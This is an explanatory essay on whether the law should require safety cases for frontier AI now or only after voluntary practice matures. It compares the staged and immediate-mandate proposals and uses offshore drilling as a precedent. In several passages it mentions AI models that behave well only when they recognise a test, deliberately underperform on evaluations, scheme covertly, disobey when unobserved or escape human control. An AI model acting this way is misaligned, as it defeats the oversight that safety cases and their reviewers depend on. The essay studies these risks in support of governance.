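# Should the law require frontier AI safety cases before the methods for testing AI are mature?

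## What a safety case is and why the timing of a legal duty was disputed

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including petrochemicals, rail, defence and aviation, adopted them later. Manufacturers had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following detailed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to think through the dangers of their own systems, as a safety case requires them to do.

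Since 2024 researchers, companies and governments have discussed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. They worried that such systems could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could escape human control. Many thought that developers, the organisations that design and train these systems, should write safety cases, but they disagreed about whether the law should require this at once or only after the methods for testing AI had matured.

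### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrates these parts with an imaginary AI model that a company offers to the public.

| Part | What the developer sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its setting and the conditions under which the argument holds | A model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account. An AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. |
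| Objectives | What "safe enough" means | The chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. |
| Arguments | The claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives | The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, because it crosses none of a list of capability limits. |
| Evidence | The facts that support each claim | Test results, expert advice on where the limits belong, a report by outside testers, and a forecast of later improvements. |

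The scope also covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and some further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must prepare a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues offered all this as an illustration and did not claim that such a case would be adequate.

The hard step in the example is getting from the evidence to the objective. Test results show that the model failed certain tasks under certain conditions, whereas the objective is a yearly probability of mass death. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use looser objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold, until risk analysis improved. There was also no agreement on what the probability should be. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) used a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the deployment period as its example. *Affirmative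 safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggested one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, without giving a period. These figures were illustrations and cover different harms, but they range from one in a thousand to one in ten million, so a regulator would still have a lot to decide.

Several more familiar documents resemble a safety case. A checklist shows that a developer followed listed practices, but the developer can tick every item while the system remains dangerous. A test report supplies evidence but not the reasoning that connects a score to a conclusion about harm. A safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and reducing risks across all its frontier systems, while a safety case concerns one system. A safety case can draw on a framework. For example, if a framework calls for extra safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a developer could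 base its safety case on the claim that a new model falls below that threshold. The developer would also have to explain why a model just below the threshold is safe enough to release.

The developer writes the safety case, since it knows the system best. A reviewer, which may be a separate team in the company, an outside auditor or a public body, then judges whether the argument holds. The company's board or a regulator usually makes the final decision, and in some industries the regulator both reviews and decides. Clymer and colleagues wanted to add a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous, so that the reviewer would hear both sides. Feakins and colleagues objected that the British defence ministry had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases had meant them to replace safety cases.

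Feakins and colleagues' larger complaint is that much of the frontier AI work that borrows the method starts with a finished model and a failure to find anything wrong with it. In established practice, engineers start the safety case during design and revise it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the tests before release are one step among many. Buhl and colleagues did recommend starting early and updating after release, so the criticism applies more to some proposals than to others. It still matters for the law, because a duty that begins on the day of release would not cover decisions made during training.

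### Four kinds of argument

A developer can argue in several ways that a system is safe. Clymer and colleagues sort these arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond.

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions (the robber is an infant).
- **Control:** the system might do harm if left free, but monitoring, isolation or other restrictions prevent it (the robber is in jail).
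- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause great harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends (the robber does not steal).
- **Deference:** an AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges the system to be safe (the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond).

They expected developers to move down this list as AI systems became more powerful.

In 2024, only inability arguments had usable tests to support them. These tests, called capability evaluations, check whether a model can do something dangerous. Specialists list the ways a user or the model itself could cause a disaster, then design harmless substitute tasks, such as answering questions about the science behind a weapon instead of building one. To bring out hidden abilities, they train the model further on worked examples of the task. If it still fails by a wide margin, they infer that it could not do the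 dangerous one. Companies were already publishing evaluation results when they released models, so a developer could write a rudimentary safety case largely by spelling out the reasoning behind those evaluations.

The other arguments lacked established methods, and nobody had tried them under real conditions. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so good behaviour alone is weak evidence that it is trustworthy. Developers did not understand models' internal workings well enough to make up for this by inspecting them. Control arguments depend on restrictions that hold against determined users and perhaps against the model, but users regularly got round the safeguards of the time. Clymer and colleagues thought AI systems were far from credible enough for arguments based on deference.

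AISI, the British government's AI Safety Institute, took a similar view in 2024. It judged that capability evaluations were enough for existing models, which could not yet cause disasters such as an irreversible loss of human control. It thought a full safety case was not yet possible for much more advanced models. In its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, published that November, AISI warned that confidence in an inability argument should fall as models improve and their test scores approach the danger thresholds. Doubts about whether the tests measure the right thing, or whether the model is deliberately underperforming, matter little when a model is far below a threshold but much more when it is close.

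### Voluntary promises in 2024

No law in 2024 required a safety case for frontier AI, and existing safety practices were mostly voluntary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the evaluation group METR, records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed safety frameworks by the Seoul AI summit that May. Two of the three had mentioned safety cases in their plans for more dangerous models. Google DeepMind listed a "safety case with red team validation" (a red team is a group that tries to break the safety measures) among its possible safeguards, and Anthropic sketched a role for "affirmative cases".

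At Seoul, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This is a strong promise on paper, but the companies set their own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and assessed for themselves whether a model had crossed them. The text contains no penalty and does not mention safety cases.

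Meanwhile, governments were building their own capacity to test models. Britain and the United States announced the first state AI safety institutes in November 2023. A year later, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), whose members described themselves as technical organisations. By then the European Union had adopted a law requiring developers to manage the risks of their most powerful models, and California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, in September 2024. Voluntary use of safety cases grew slowly. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several leading developers referred to safety cases in their frameworks by November 2025, but adoption was still limited and experts still disputed whether the method suits general-purpose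 AI.

### Three things a mandate can mean

People who argue about a "mandate" for safety cases may have different laws in mind. A legislature could create three distinct powers.

Under a submission duty, developers must send a safety case to a public body. Submitting a weak case still satisfies the duty, and the body cannot punish the developer or delay a release. Buhl and colleagues saw this as a possible interim measure because officials would gain practice in reading safety cases before anyone relied on their judgement.

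An adequacy duty goes further and requires the argument to be sound. A reviewer has to judge the argument, possibly after the model is already in use, and a developer whose argument is unsound has broken the law even if nobody has been hurt yet. After an accident, officials could also use the safety case to decide whether the developer had been negligent.

A blocking power lets a regulator keep a model off the market until it accepts the safety case. Regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail work this way when they license a facility. The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) proposes a stricter rule, banning AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer first provides positive evidence of safety. It also acknowledges that, in practice, AI experts did not know how to provide such evidence.

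The usual objections apply more strongly to some of these laws than to others. Immature tests are a mild problem for a submission duty, since a developer can report weak evidence honestly and explain its limits. They are a serious problem for a blocking power, because the regulator must either stop models that may be harmless or approve them on evidence it does not trust. The risk of empty paperwork, by contrast, is greatest where nobody has the power to reject a bad argument. A person could therefore consistently support a submission duty in 2024 and oppose a blocking power, and an argument for or against "mandatory safety cases" means little unless it specifies which kind of law is meant.

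### The two positions and what divides them

Under a voluntary-first approach, developers write safety cases voluntarily now, and governments consider a legal duty once methods and reviewers are ready. Buhl and colleagues set out a version of this approach. Supporters of an immediate mandate want the legal duty now and expect methods to improve under it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for mandatory risk assessments and for developers to carry the burden of proof. They wanted governments to set the risk thresholds, hire experts to assess the safety cases and hold developers liable for false safety claims. Wasil and colleagues also wanted the law to require developers to show regulators that risks stay below limits set by the regulators.

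The positions overlap more than these labels suggest. Buhl and colleagues also held that nobody should deploy a sufficiently advanced system until an adequate safety case for it is possible, and Bengio and colleagues accepted voluntary commitments as a temporary measure until regulation was complete. The two groups disagree mostly about the years before then, on four points.

One dispute was whether capability evaluations were good enough for a law to rely on. Bengio and colleagues wrote that such tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. Supporters of the voluntary-first path could take this as a reason to wait, since a reviewer would have no firm standard to apply. Bengio and colleagues concluded instead that if the state cannot prove that a model is dangerous, the developer should have to show that it is safe, with a large margin for error.

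A legal duty might also produce compliance theatre, documents that satisfy a requirement without anyone examining or reducing the risk. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Buhl and colleagues conceded that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. AI may have made the problem worse. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that a well-made safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system, but that haste and AI-generated text have made it weaker evidence. Voluntary documents can also lack substance. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collected complaints that the companies' own frameworks defined their thresholds loosely and gave outsiders little they could verify.

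Lock-in is the worry that early rules would fix weak methods in place, because rules are slow to change. This should be less of a problem for safety cases than for detailed technical rules, because the developer chooses the method and has to defend it. The advantage shrinks if regulators turn accepted arguments into fixed requirements. Clymer and colleagues recommended something close to that, with flexible guidelines first and "hard standards" later where appropriate. Feakins and colleagues objected that this defeats the purpose of a document meant to change with the system. Bengio and colleagues hoped to keep the law adaptable through requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows.

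The last point is whether developers would shape the standard to suit themselves. They hold most of the expertise and see new models first, so any regulator will rely on them for information. Buhl and colleagues thought safety cases could either increase or reduce this risk, because a reviewer's subjective judgement leaves room for favours, but lobbyists may find it easier to influence the writing of detailed rules. Waiting does not remove the problem, because lawmakers can base the law on companies' voluntary documents. Pistillo thought legislators might incorporate safety frameworks into regulation, and Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to use the best company commitments when setting standards for everyone.

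## The argument for voluntary safety cases first

The idea that voluntary practice can prepare the way for law is older than the interest in AI safety cases. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that a legal regime for frontier AI would need a process for writing safety standards, reporting that lets officials see what developers are doing, and some way to make developers comply. The 24 authors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought self-regulation "unlikely to provide sufficient protection" but still wanted governments to encourage it. Companies that agree on standards and auditors who learn to check them build up the skills and organisations that stricter regulation later depends on. European product safety law has worked in a similar way since the 1980s, relying on technical standards to settle what a phrase such as "sufficiently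 robust" means in practice.

Anderljung and colleagues also warned against hurrying, because premature rules could lock in poor methods, heavy regulatory burdens could slow AI safety research, and a regulator with too few experts could come under the influence of the companies it supervises. They reserved licensing, which requires government permission before release, for the most dangerous activities, and thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. But they also saw a danger in moving too slowly, and thought some standards, including risk assessment before release and scrutiny by outside experts, already suited the models of the time.

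Holden Karnofsky made a related argument for "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to adopt certain safeguards if its model gains a certain capability. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), he thought companies could make these promises without first agreeing on how near the danger was, and that the promises could serve as a prototype for regulation.

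### The recommendations of October 2024

Markus Anderljung also co-wrote *Safety cases for frontier AI* with Buhl and three others, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper sets out a staged path for safety cases. It recommends that each company write safety cases for its next generation of systems, starting with a sketch when it plans a training run, so that the sketch can guide the choice of safeguards. It also recommends that one team write the case and another review it before senior managers decide. The company should then share the result with governments and consider giving outside researchers and the public an edited version.

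The firmest request was that companies promise not to deploy future generations of systems until a safety case has passed internal review. Buhl and colleagues suggested that companies might make this promise for the next generation, given the uncertainty about what it could do. Only the company would enforce the promise, since its own staff would review the safety case.

The advice to governments was milder. They should obtain voluntary commitments, set up a secure way to receive safety cases, support research and templates, and help outside auditors and testers establish themselves. The last recommendation is to "consider" using safety cases in law. Buhl and colleagues thought this more likely to be appropriate if AI kept advancing rapidly, basic best practices existed, and the regulator had enough skilled staff to review safety cases well. They set no date, gave no way to measure these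 conditions, and did not say who should decide when the conditions are met. A government could therefore follow the advice without ever putting safety cases into law.

### Which obstacles justify waiting

Buhl and colleagues discussed five obstacles to using safety cases in decisions. They warned that if nobody addressed these, using safety cases "may be inadvisable" because people might rely too heavily on unreliable or biased conclusions. But they treated only one of the five as a reason for regulators to hold off.

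One reason to delay a legal requirement is the lack of an agreed method. Experts disagreed about how much assurance existing tests provide, and Buhl and colleagues expected the disagreement to grow as systems became more capable. Developers should write safety cases anyway, because that is how the method improves. Regulators, however, "may also want to delay" until they can tell developers what they expect. This is a limited reason for delay because, according to Buhl and colleagues, standards will need repeated revision, so a regulator cannot sensibly wait for a finished one.

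Buhl and colleagues saw no need to wait for missing safeguards before using safety cases in decisions. They thought that showing a seriously dangerous system to be safe might take scientific breakthroughs, but they opposed deploying such a system without an adequate safety case. If the developer cannot make the case, not deploying is the right outcome. Their position is close to what supporters of an immediate mandate want, except that without a law the developer alone decides whether to follow it.

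A public body must also be able to store safety cases securely, because they will contain trade secrets and sensitive details about dangerous capabilities. Somebody must be able to check that body's decisions, for instance through appeals or regular audits. Buhl and colleagues presented this as work to do and did not suggest postponing anything because of it.

Buhl and colleagues wrote that good reviewers need expertise in both AI and risk assessment, enough time, access to the model and the power to demand information, and that a government may have to pay unusually high salaries to get them. Experience in other industries, including the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006, had shown that errors and wishful thinking survive in safety cases when review is weak. Still, Buhl and colleagues did not think safety cases had to wait for a fully capable review body. They argued that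 reviewers get better with practice, and that decision-makers should put less weight on safety cases until they do.

The last obstacle is the shortage of independent organisations that could supply evidence, advise the reviewer or review a whole case. Buhl and colleagues wrote that this shortage "need not delay" adoption.

The argument for waiting is therefore only an argument against letting decisions depend on safety cases before anyone can say what a good one looks like. It is not a reason to delay writing, collecting or commenting on them.

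### Two steps short of a licence

Buhl and colleagues offered two ways to start using safety cases before regulators are ready to rule on them. One is to require developers to submit safety cases without giving officials the power to reject weak ones. They saw this as an extension of reporting requirements such as those in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which was then in force. The order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report the results of their red-team tests. Officials could use what they learned from the safety cases to write rules for models behind the frontier. Officials would gain stronger powers only if evidence emerged that future models pose serious risk.

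This trigger differs from the conditions in the recommendations, which concern whether methods and reviewers are ready. Evidence of serious danger could easily emerge before they are, and Buhl and colleagues did not say what a government should do in that case.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers may hold back from reporting unless they know that their rivals will also take part and face the same business risks. One voluntary remedy would be a bond, which each company pays in advance and gets back in instalments for as long as it reports in good faith. A legal duty would bind every company at once, but a company that must disclose its test results may prefer to test less thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues proposed protecting companies from some of the legal liability that disclosure might create, and punishing negligent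 or deliberate misreporting. Such penalties would fit a duty to submit safety cases quite well, because an official can punish a false statement without having to judge whether the safety argument is good enough.

The other step is a provisional review body, which would at first give advice and feedback on safety cases and "eventually" take on the power to decide. It could start work without a new law by commenting on safety cases that developers send in voluntarily. Buhl and colleagues did not say when its advice should become binding.

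If a government took both steps at once, companies would have a legal duty from the start, although a weak one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar sequence that begins with a legal requirement to notify the government before a frontier training run. Later, companies might have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval in advance, as for a rocket launch. The pace would depend on how capable and risky AI systems become, whereas Buhl and colleagues recommend that the law also wait for best practices and capable reviewers.

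### Safety cases compared with specific rules

A government that regulates can either tell developers which tests and safeguards to use, or let them choose and require them to defend their choices in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues compared these approaches, drawing on earlier writing about safety cases and regulation by broad principles, including work by their co-author Jonas Schuett and others.

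| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Rules go out of date and are hard to change. Developers have little reason to do more than the rules require. | Developers can use whatever methods suit a new system. |
| Responsibility | The regulator must work out which practices are adequate, with less information than the developers have. | The developer must work this out and justify it. |
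| Consistency | Officials can apply the same objective test to everyone. | The result depends on the reviewer's judgement. |
| Public scrutiny | Rules are usually public, clear and fairly short. | The documents may be long, technical and partly secret. |
| Gaming | Developers can exploit loopholes and gaps. | A poor case may get past a reviewer. |
| Capture | Lobbyists may find the drafting process an easy target. | Reviewers have more room for favours, and the regulator may build up less expertise of its own. |
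| Cost to developers | Often lower, with more legal certainty, unless the rules are badly drafted. | Often higher. |
| Cost to the regulator | Rules are expensive to write and update but cheap to check. | The system may be cheaper to set up, but each review takes a lot of work. |

Buhl and colleagues treat lock-in as a fault of specific rules, since safety cases leave the choice of method open. Their argument favours safety cases over specific rules whenever the law is passed, so people who cite lock-in as a reason to postpone all legislation are applying it more broadly than Buhl and colleagues did. The warning about premature action in Anderljung and colleagues also applies best to detailed requirements, and the remedy they proposed was to update the requirements regularly with technical advice.

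The argument against an early adequacy duty is that reviewers may apply it inconsistently. If they have no shared idea of an adequate case, two developers with similar evidence may get different verdicts, and neither can know in advance what will pass. A company could fairly complain about that. The complaint is weaker against a submission duty, because the verdict has no consequences for the company.

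Buhl and colleagues thought the arguments, on balance, favoured safety cases for frontier AI. Experts could not say with confidence which specific measures would make a system safe enough, and developers held most of the knowledge, although the new government institutes were narrowing the gap. Only a few companies were at the frontier, and they could afford the work. Buhl and colleagues rated it only "possible" that the risk is high enough to justify the cost, because experts disagree, but they found this hard to rule out for future systems.

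They also noted that a shortage of capable officials does not clearly favour either approach, because officials are needed both to write rules and to review safety cases. A government without experts would therefore gain little by choosing rules, and its lack of experts is a reason to hire some whichever approach it prefers.

Safety cases and specific rules can also work together. A regulator might write specific rules for well-understood dangers, or require certain safeguards from everyone. As frontier AI advances, it could turn the best practices from past safety cases into rules for later systems of similar capability. This brings back some rigidity, but mostly for systems that officials have had time to understand.

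### Does voluntary practice teach the reviewers?

The staged path depends on people learning from voluntary safety cases, and there is some evidence that they do. By 2024 AISI had begun working on safety case sketches with two frontier AI companies and with outside research groups, including the Centre for the Governance of AI. AISI, a public body, was gaining experience without any legal power over the companies. However, a sketch is only a best guess at how an argument might go, and reading one is not the same as deciding whether a particular model may go on sale.

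A fuller test came after Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all, and completed only one round of comments. Some had not worked on safety cases before, and the group learned a good deal about reviewing them. For example, they advise reviewers to work out for themselves how a system could cause harm before reading the developer's account, so that they do not overlook the same risks.

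The reviewers got no practice in deciding, though. They could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to deploy the model or had written it as a research exercise. The company clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but there was little other contact. It had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They had no hazard analysis and no full account of which Google staff would use the model and for what. With closer contact, they wrote, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents, which an official with the power to demand information could do in the first week.

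Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. If each submitted two safety cases a year and each case took four person-months to review, one round of review would occupy about eight full-time people. This is a rough estimate, and a serious review would need several rounds and more documents, but the number of staff does not look prohibitive. It is harder to find people with the right knowledge. It is also harder to review cases quickly enough, because a company about to release a model will not want to wait three months for the first comments.

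Voluntary publication also exposes open developers to criticism that companies publishing nothing avoid. Google DeepMind's case was unusually explicit about its reasoning and possible weak points, and it drew a published list of faults, including vague terms, missing analysis and test results that gave only weak support to its main conclusions. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledged that such criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases in future. Under a duty to submit safety cases, careful developers would no longer be the only ones exposed, and reviewers would also see the weaker cases, which regulators most need to learn to recognise.

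### What would make "later" arrive

Two of the conditions set by Buhl and colleagues are harder to meet than they appear. The regulator needs skilled staff before it can rely on safety cases, but governments tend to fund staff when there is work for them to do. Kolt and colleagues listed funding for government expertise among the benefits of a regulatory regime, but not among the mechanisms for the voluntary route. If they are right, the law would supply part of the capacity it is supposed to wait for. Requiring developers to submit safety cases is one way to address this, since reading them would justify a budget for staff.

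The condition about best practices is hard to meet because those practices will keep changing. Regulators would practise on inability arguments, which developers will have to abandon as models become more dangerous. Buhl and colleagues expected the stakes to be higher by then, so practice with today's arguments may leave regulators poorly prepared when preparation matters most. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues wrote that AI developers still lacked relevant standards, whereas car makers have an international standard for functional safety.

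Some researchers doubt that immature methods are the main obstacle. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a post that collects specialists' opinions, Joshua Clymer thinks developers could already write comprehensive safety cases but find that publishing them is "more work than it's worth". He adds that Americans associate the method with hundreds of pages, slow review and European regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, expects safety cases to have only a small effect on companies' behaviour, especially at the less responsible ones, and doubts that a company would voluntarily slow down because it could not write a strong one. If they are right, better methods will not lead to a law without political will.

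Offshore oil drilling in the United States offers a precedent for starting with a voluntary standard, though it concerns safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for controlling hazards, rather than safety cases. Control Global's *SEMS After Deepwater Horizon* explains that the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, wrote a recommended standard in response to the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea. According to BSEE (2023), the federal offshore safety regulator, these systems date to 1993 in American waters and remained voluntary until 2010. The National Academies found that companies did not fully embrace the standard during that period, although the regulator at the time had promoted such systems for many years. That regulator announced in 2006 that it was considering a rule, and it held a public meeting on a proposed one in September 2009. Control Global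 describes slow progress and strong resistance from industry.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Less than six months later the government made the institute's whole standard compulsory, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2010). The regulator, BOEMRE, correctly stresses in its *SEMS Fact Sheet* that it had proposed the rule before the explosion, so the disaster did not create the idea of a mandate. Yet no mandate was in force when the rig exploded, even though officials had wanted one for years and a written standard had existed for 17 years.

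The harm caused by the delay is hard to measure. Weaver reports in a law review article that from 2004 to 2009 deaths per hour worked were more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, and that the national commission on the spill thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. The comparison is between whole regulatory systems, so it cannot show how many deaths an earlier duty would have prevented.

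The offshore history partly supports Buhl and colleagues, since the government could adopt a complete standard so quickly only because industry had already written one. Had the law come in 1990, officials would have had to draft the standard from scratch. An early adequacy duty could also do harm. If an inexperienced reviewer accepts a weak safety case, the developer can point to official approval, and the public may trust the system more than the evidence warrants. Buhl and colleagues also include a submission duty in their scheme, so they are not committed to waiting for companies to volunteer.

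They could also say that the method is improving through use. In a later AISI post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues conceded that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. The open questions they listed included how to word the main claim, how to measure confidence in an argument and how far to rely on capability evaluations. They were optimistic that writing more sketches and templates would help solve many of these, and they thought safety cases were, for the time being, most useful for decisions inside companies.

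None of these replies supplies the missing trigger, but a legislature could do so without claiming to know when the methods will be ready. It could require developers to submit safety cases now and set a date by which the review body must recommend either requiring those cases to be adequate or delaying that requirement further, with published reasons. Buhl and colleagues did not propose this, but their argument does not rule it out.

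## The argument for a legal duty at once

Supporters of an immediate legal duty accepted most of the facts Buhl and colleagues used to argue for a staged path, but concluded that the law should place the burden of proof on developers straight away. Akash (2023) had already written in *Reframing the burden of proof* that companies should prove their models safe, instead of leaving auditors to prove them dangerous. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also called on developers to demonstrate safety both before training their systems and before deploying them. Three papers published between May and July 2024 developed this idea in different ways.

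### From unreliable tests to a burden on developers

Bengio wrote the May paper with 24 others, including Geoffrey Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several researchers at Chinese universities. Their argument for a burden of proof has five steps.

1. Tests can miss a danger. In 2024 capability evaluations were spot-checks and attempted demonstrations in particular settings. A model that fails a task during testing may manage it in a slightly different setting, or after its developer improves it. People have often discovered a model's capabilities only after its release.
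2. Governments may be unable to fill the gap, because it is unclear whether they can quickly build the expertise to test models reliably themselves.
3. A clean test result therefore does not show that a powerful model is safe. If the law allowed every release that officials could not prove dangerous, it would also allow the dangerous models that the tests had missed.
4. Such a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, so being unprepared costs far more than preparing too early.
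5. Developers know their own systems best, and companies in aviation, medical devices and defence software already write safety cases. Developers should therefore have to show that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits.

The argument depends heavily on its fourth step. Most products reach the market with some uncertainty about their dangers, and the law deals with faults as they appear. This is reasonable if the harm is limited and the maker can recall the product. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged a lack of consensus about how extreme risks from AI arise. Someone who thinks these risks are remote could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer ordinary product law.

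Moving the burden of proof to the developer changes what happens when test results are unclear, though it produces no new evidence, since the developer would run much the same tests as an official. If the state carries the burden, a model with unclear results can be released, whereas a developer who carries it must find better evidence, add safeguards or hold the model back. Bengio and colleagues wanted a large safety margin, so a model that only just fails a dangerous task would not count as safe. Better tests would justify smaller margins, which gives developers a commercial reason to improve the tests.

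Review is the weakest part of an immediate duty, because officials who lack the expertise to test a model would still have to judge the developer's argument about it. Bengio and colleagues proposed giving outside auditors deep access from the start of development, including the right to inspect a model's internal workings and to train it further. They expected oversight bodies to need far more money and talent than almost any existing policy plan would give them. Their proposal therefore needs a capable public body as much as the voluntary-first path does, but it would create the duty and the body together.

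### Requirements that tighten with capability

Bengio and colleagues tied the strictest rules to capability milestones so that they would not apply at once. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could then support the same law, because those rules would apply only if the advance happened. They argue that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict how much those systems may do on their own, and halt work until adequate protections exist. In terms of the three kinds of mandate, this is an adequacy duty with a blocking power held in reserve.

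If the law's stricter rules apply only once a model reaches a capability milestone, they depend on tests that can miss a capability. A missed capability would leave the weaker rules in force. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting the milestones well below the dangerous level, or by adding a trigger that is easier to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using the computing power spent on training as a first filter. Developers can measure and forecast it early, but it is a very imperfect guide to risk, so it should decide only which models get closer scrutiny.

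Bengio and colleagues also asked major companies to promptly make detailed "if-then" commitments and open them to independent scrutiny. Karnofsky saw such commitments as a prototype for regulation, but Bengio and colleagues meant them mainly to cover the gap until regulation was complete, and did not make regulation depend on how well the commitments worked.

### Limits set by regulators

In June 2024 Wasil and colleagues proposed that a regulator list the kinds of harm that matter and set an acceptable level of risk for each. Developers would then have to present evidence that their activities stay below every limit. They call this "affirmative safety", because a lack of evidence of danger is not enough. David Krueger, one of the co-authors, had also signed the paper by Bengio and colleagues.

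| Example limit | Kinds of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | AI-enabled biological weapons; AI-enabled cyberattacks; other major threats to national security; widespread loss of control over AI |
| 1 in 10,000 | Widespread increases in discrimination; misinformation that threatens democratic institutions |
| 1 in 1,000 | An unprecedented concentration of power; an unexpected economic shock |

These illustrative figures have no time period, and a probability means little without one. The industrial precedents in the same paper do include one. For example, American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Koessler and colleagues explain that aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. For AI, they suggest 12 months because it matches the business cycle, but note that building a biological weapon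 might take several years, and a one-year limit would miss that harm.

The period that the limit covers makes a large difference. Wasil and colleagues apply the limit to each developer. Suppose that twelve developers each just meet the limit of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons. Their combined risk over a decade is about 1 in 830 if the limit covers one year, and about 1 in 8,300 if it covers ten. The number of categories also matters, since four separate limits of 1 in 100,000 allow each developer a combined risk of 4 in 100,000. American regulators of rocket launches faced the same issue when they replaced three limits of 30 in a million, one for each danger, with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

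The example limits are also looser than they look. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. If the limit for biological weapons is yearly, it is ten times the highest of these. The comparison is rough because Wasil and colleagues describe the harm as a "major global security risk" and do not count deaths. Still, it suggests that developers had less trouble with the strictness of the limits than with producing any credible estimate to compare with them.

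### What counts as proof, and what if nobody has it

Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model and about the company that builds it. They describe three sorts of technical evidence.

- **Behavioural evidence** comes from a model's outputs. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice trains an AI system to do a task and an expert then checks the result. The expert can tell whether the system learned the task or only learned to give answers that the novice would believe.
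- **Cognitive evidence** comes from a model's internal workings. A tester could prepare 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, although some of them have learned to disobey when they infer that nobody is paying attention. The developer must pick these out by inspecting the models' internals.
- **Developmental evidence** comes from the way a developer builds a system, such as mathematical proof that a training method produces certain safety properties.

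The company could also show that it protects its models from theft, that its staff take safety seriously, and that it can respond to an emergency. International teams already assess staff attitudes to safety at nuclear plants through site visits, interviews, surveys and reviews of past decisions.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that little of this was ready. Research on models' internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and frontier systems had few formal guarantees. Developers could therefore offer mostly test results and evidence about their own organisation, neither of which gives a probability such as 1 in 100,000.

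The paper does not say directly what should happen if no developer can meet a limit, but Wasil and colleagues strongly agreed with guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, that development and deployment should cease when a system's risks are unacceptable, until people can manage them. Ideally, they added, a regulator would decide when that point had come. NIST's guidance plainly covers a system known to be dangerous, but it is less clear about a system whose developer has too little evidence to show whether the risk is acceptable. Under a burden of proof, that developer fails too, so a regulator might have to stop a harmless model because nobody can measure its risk.

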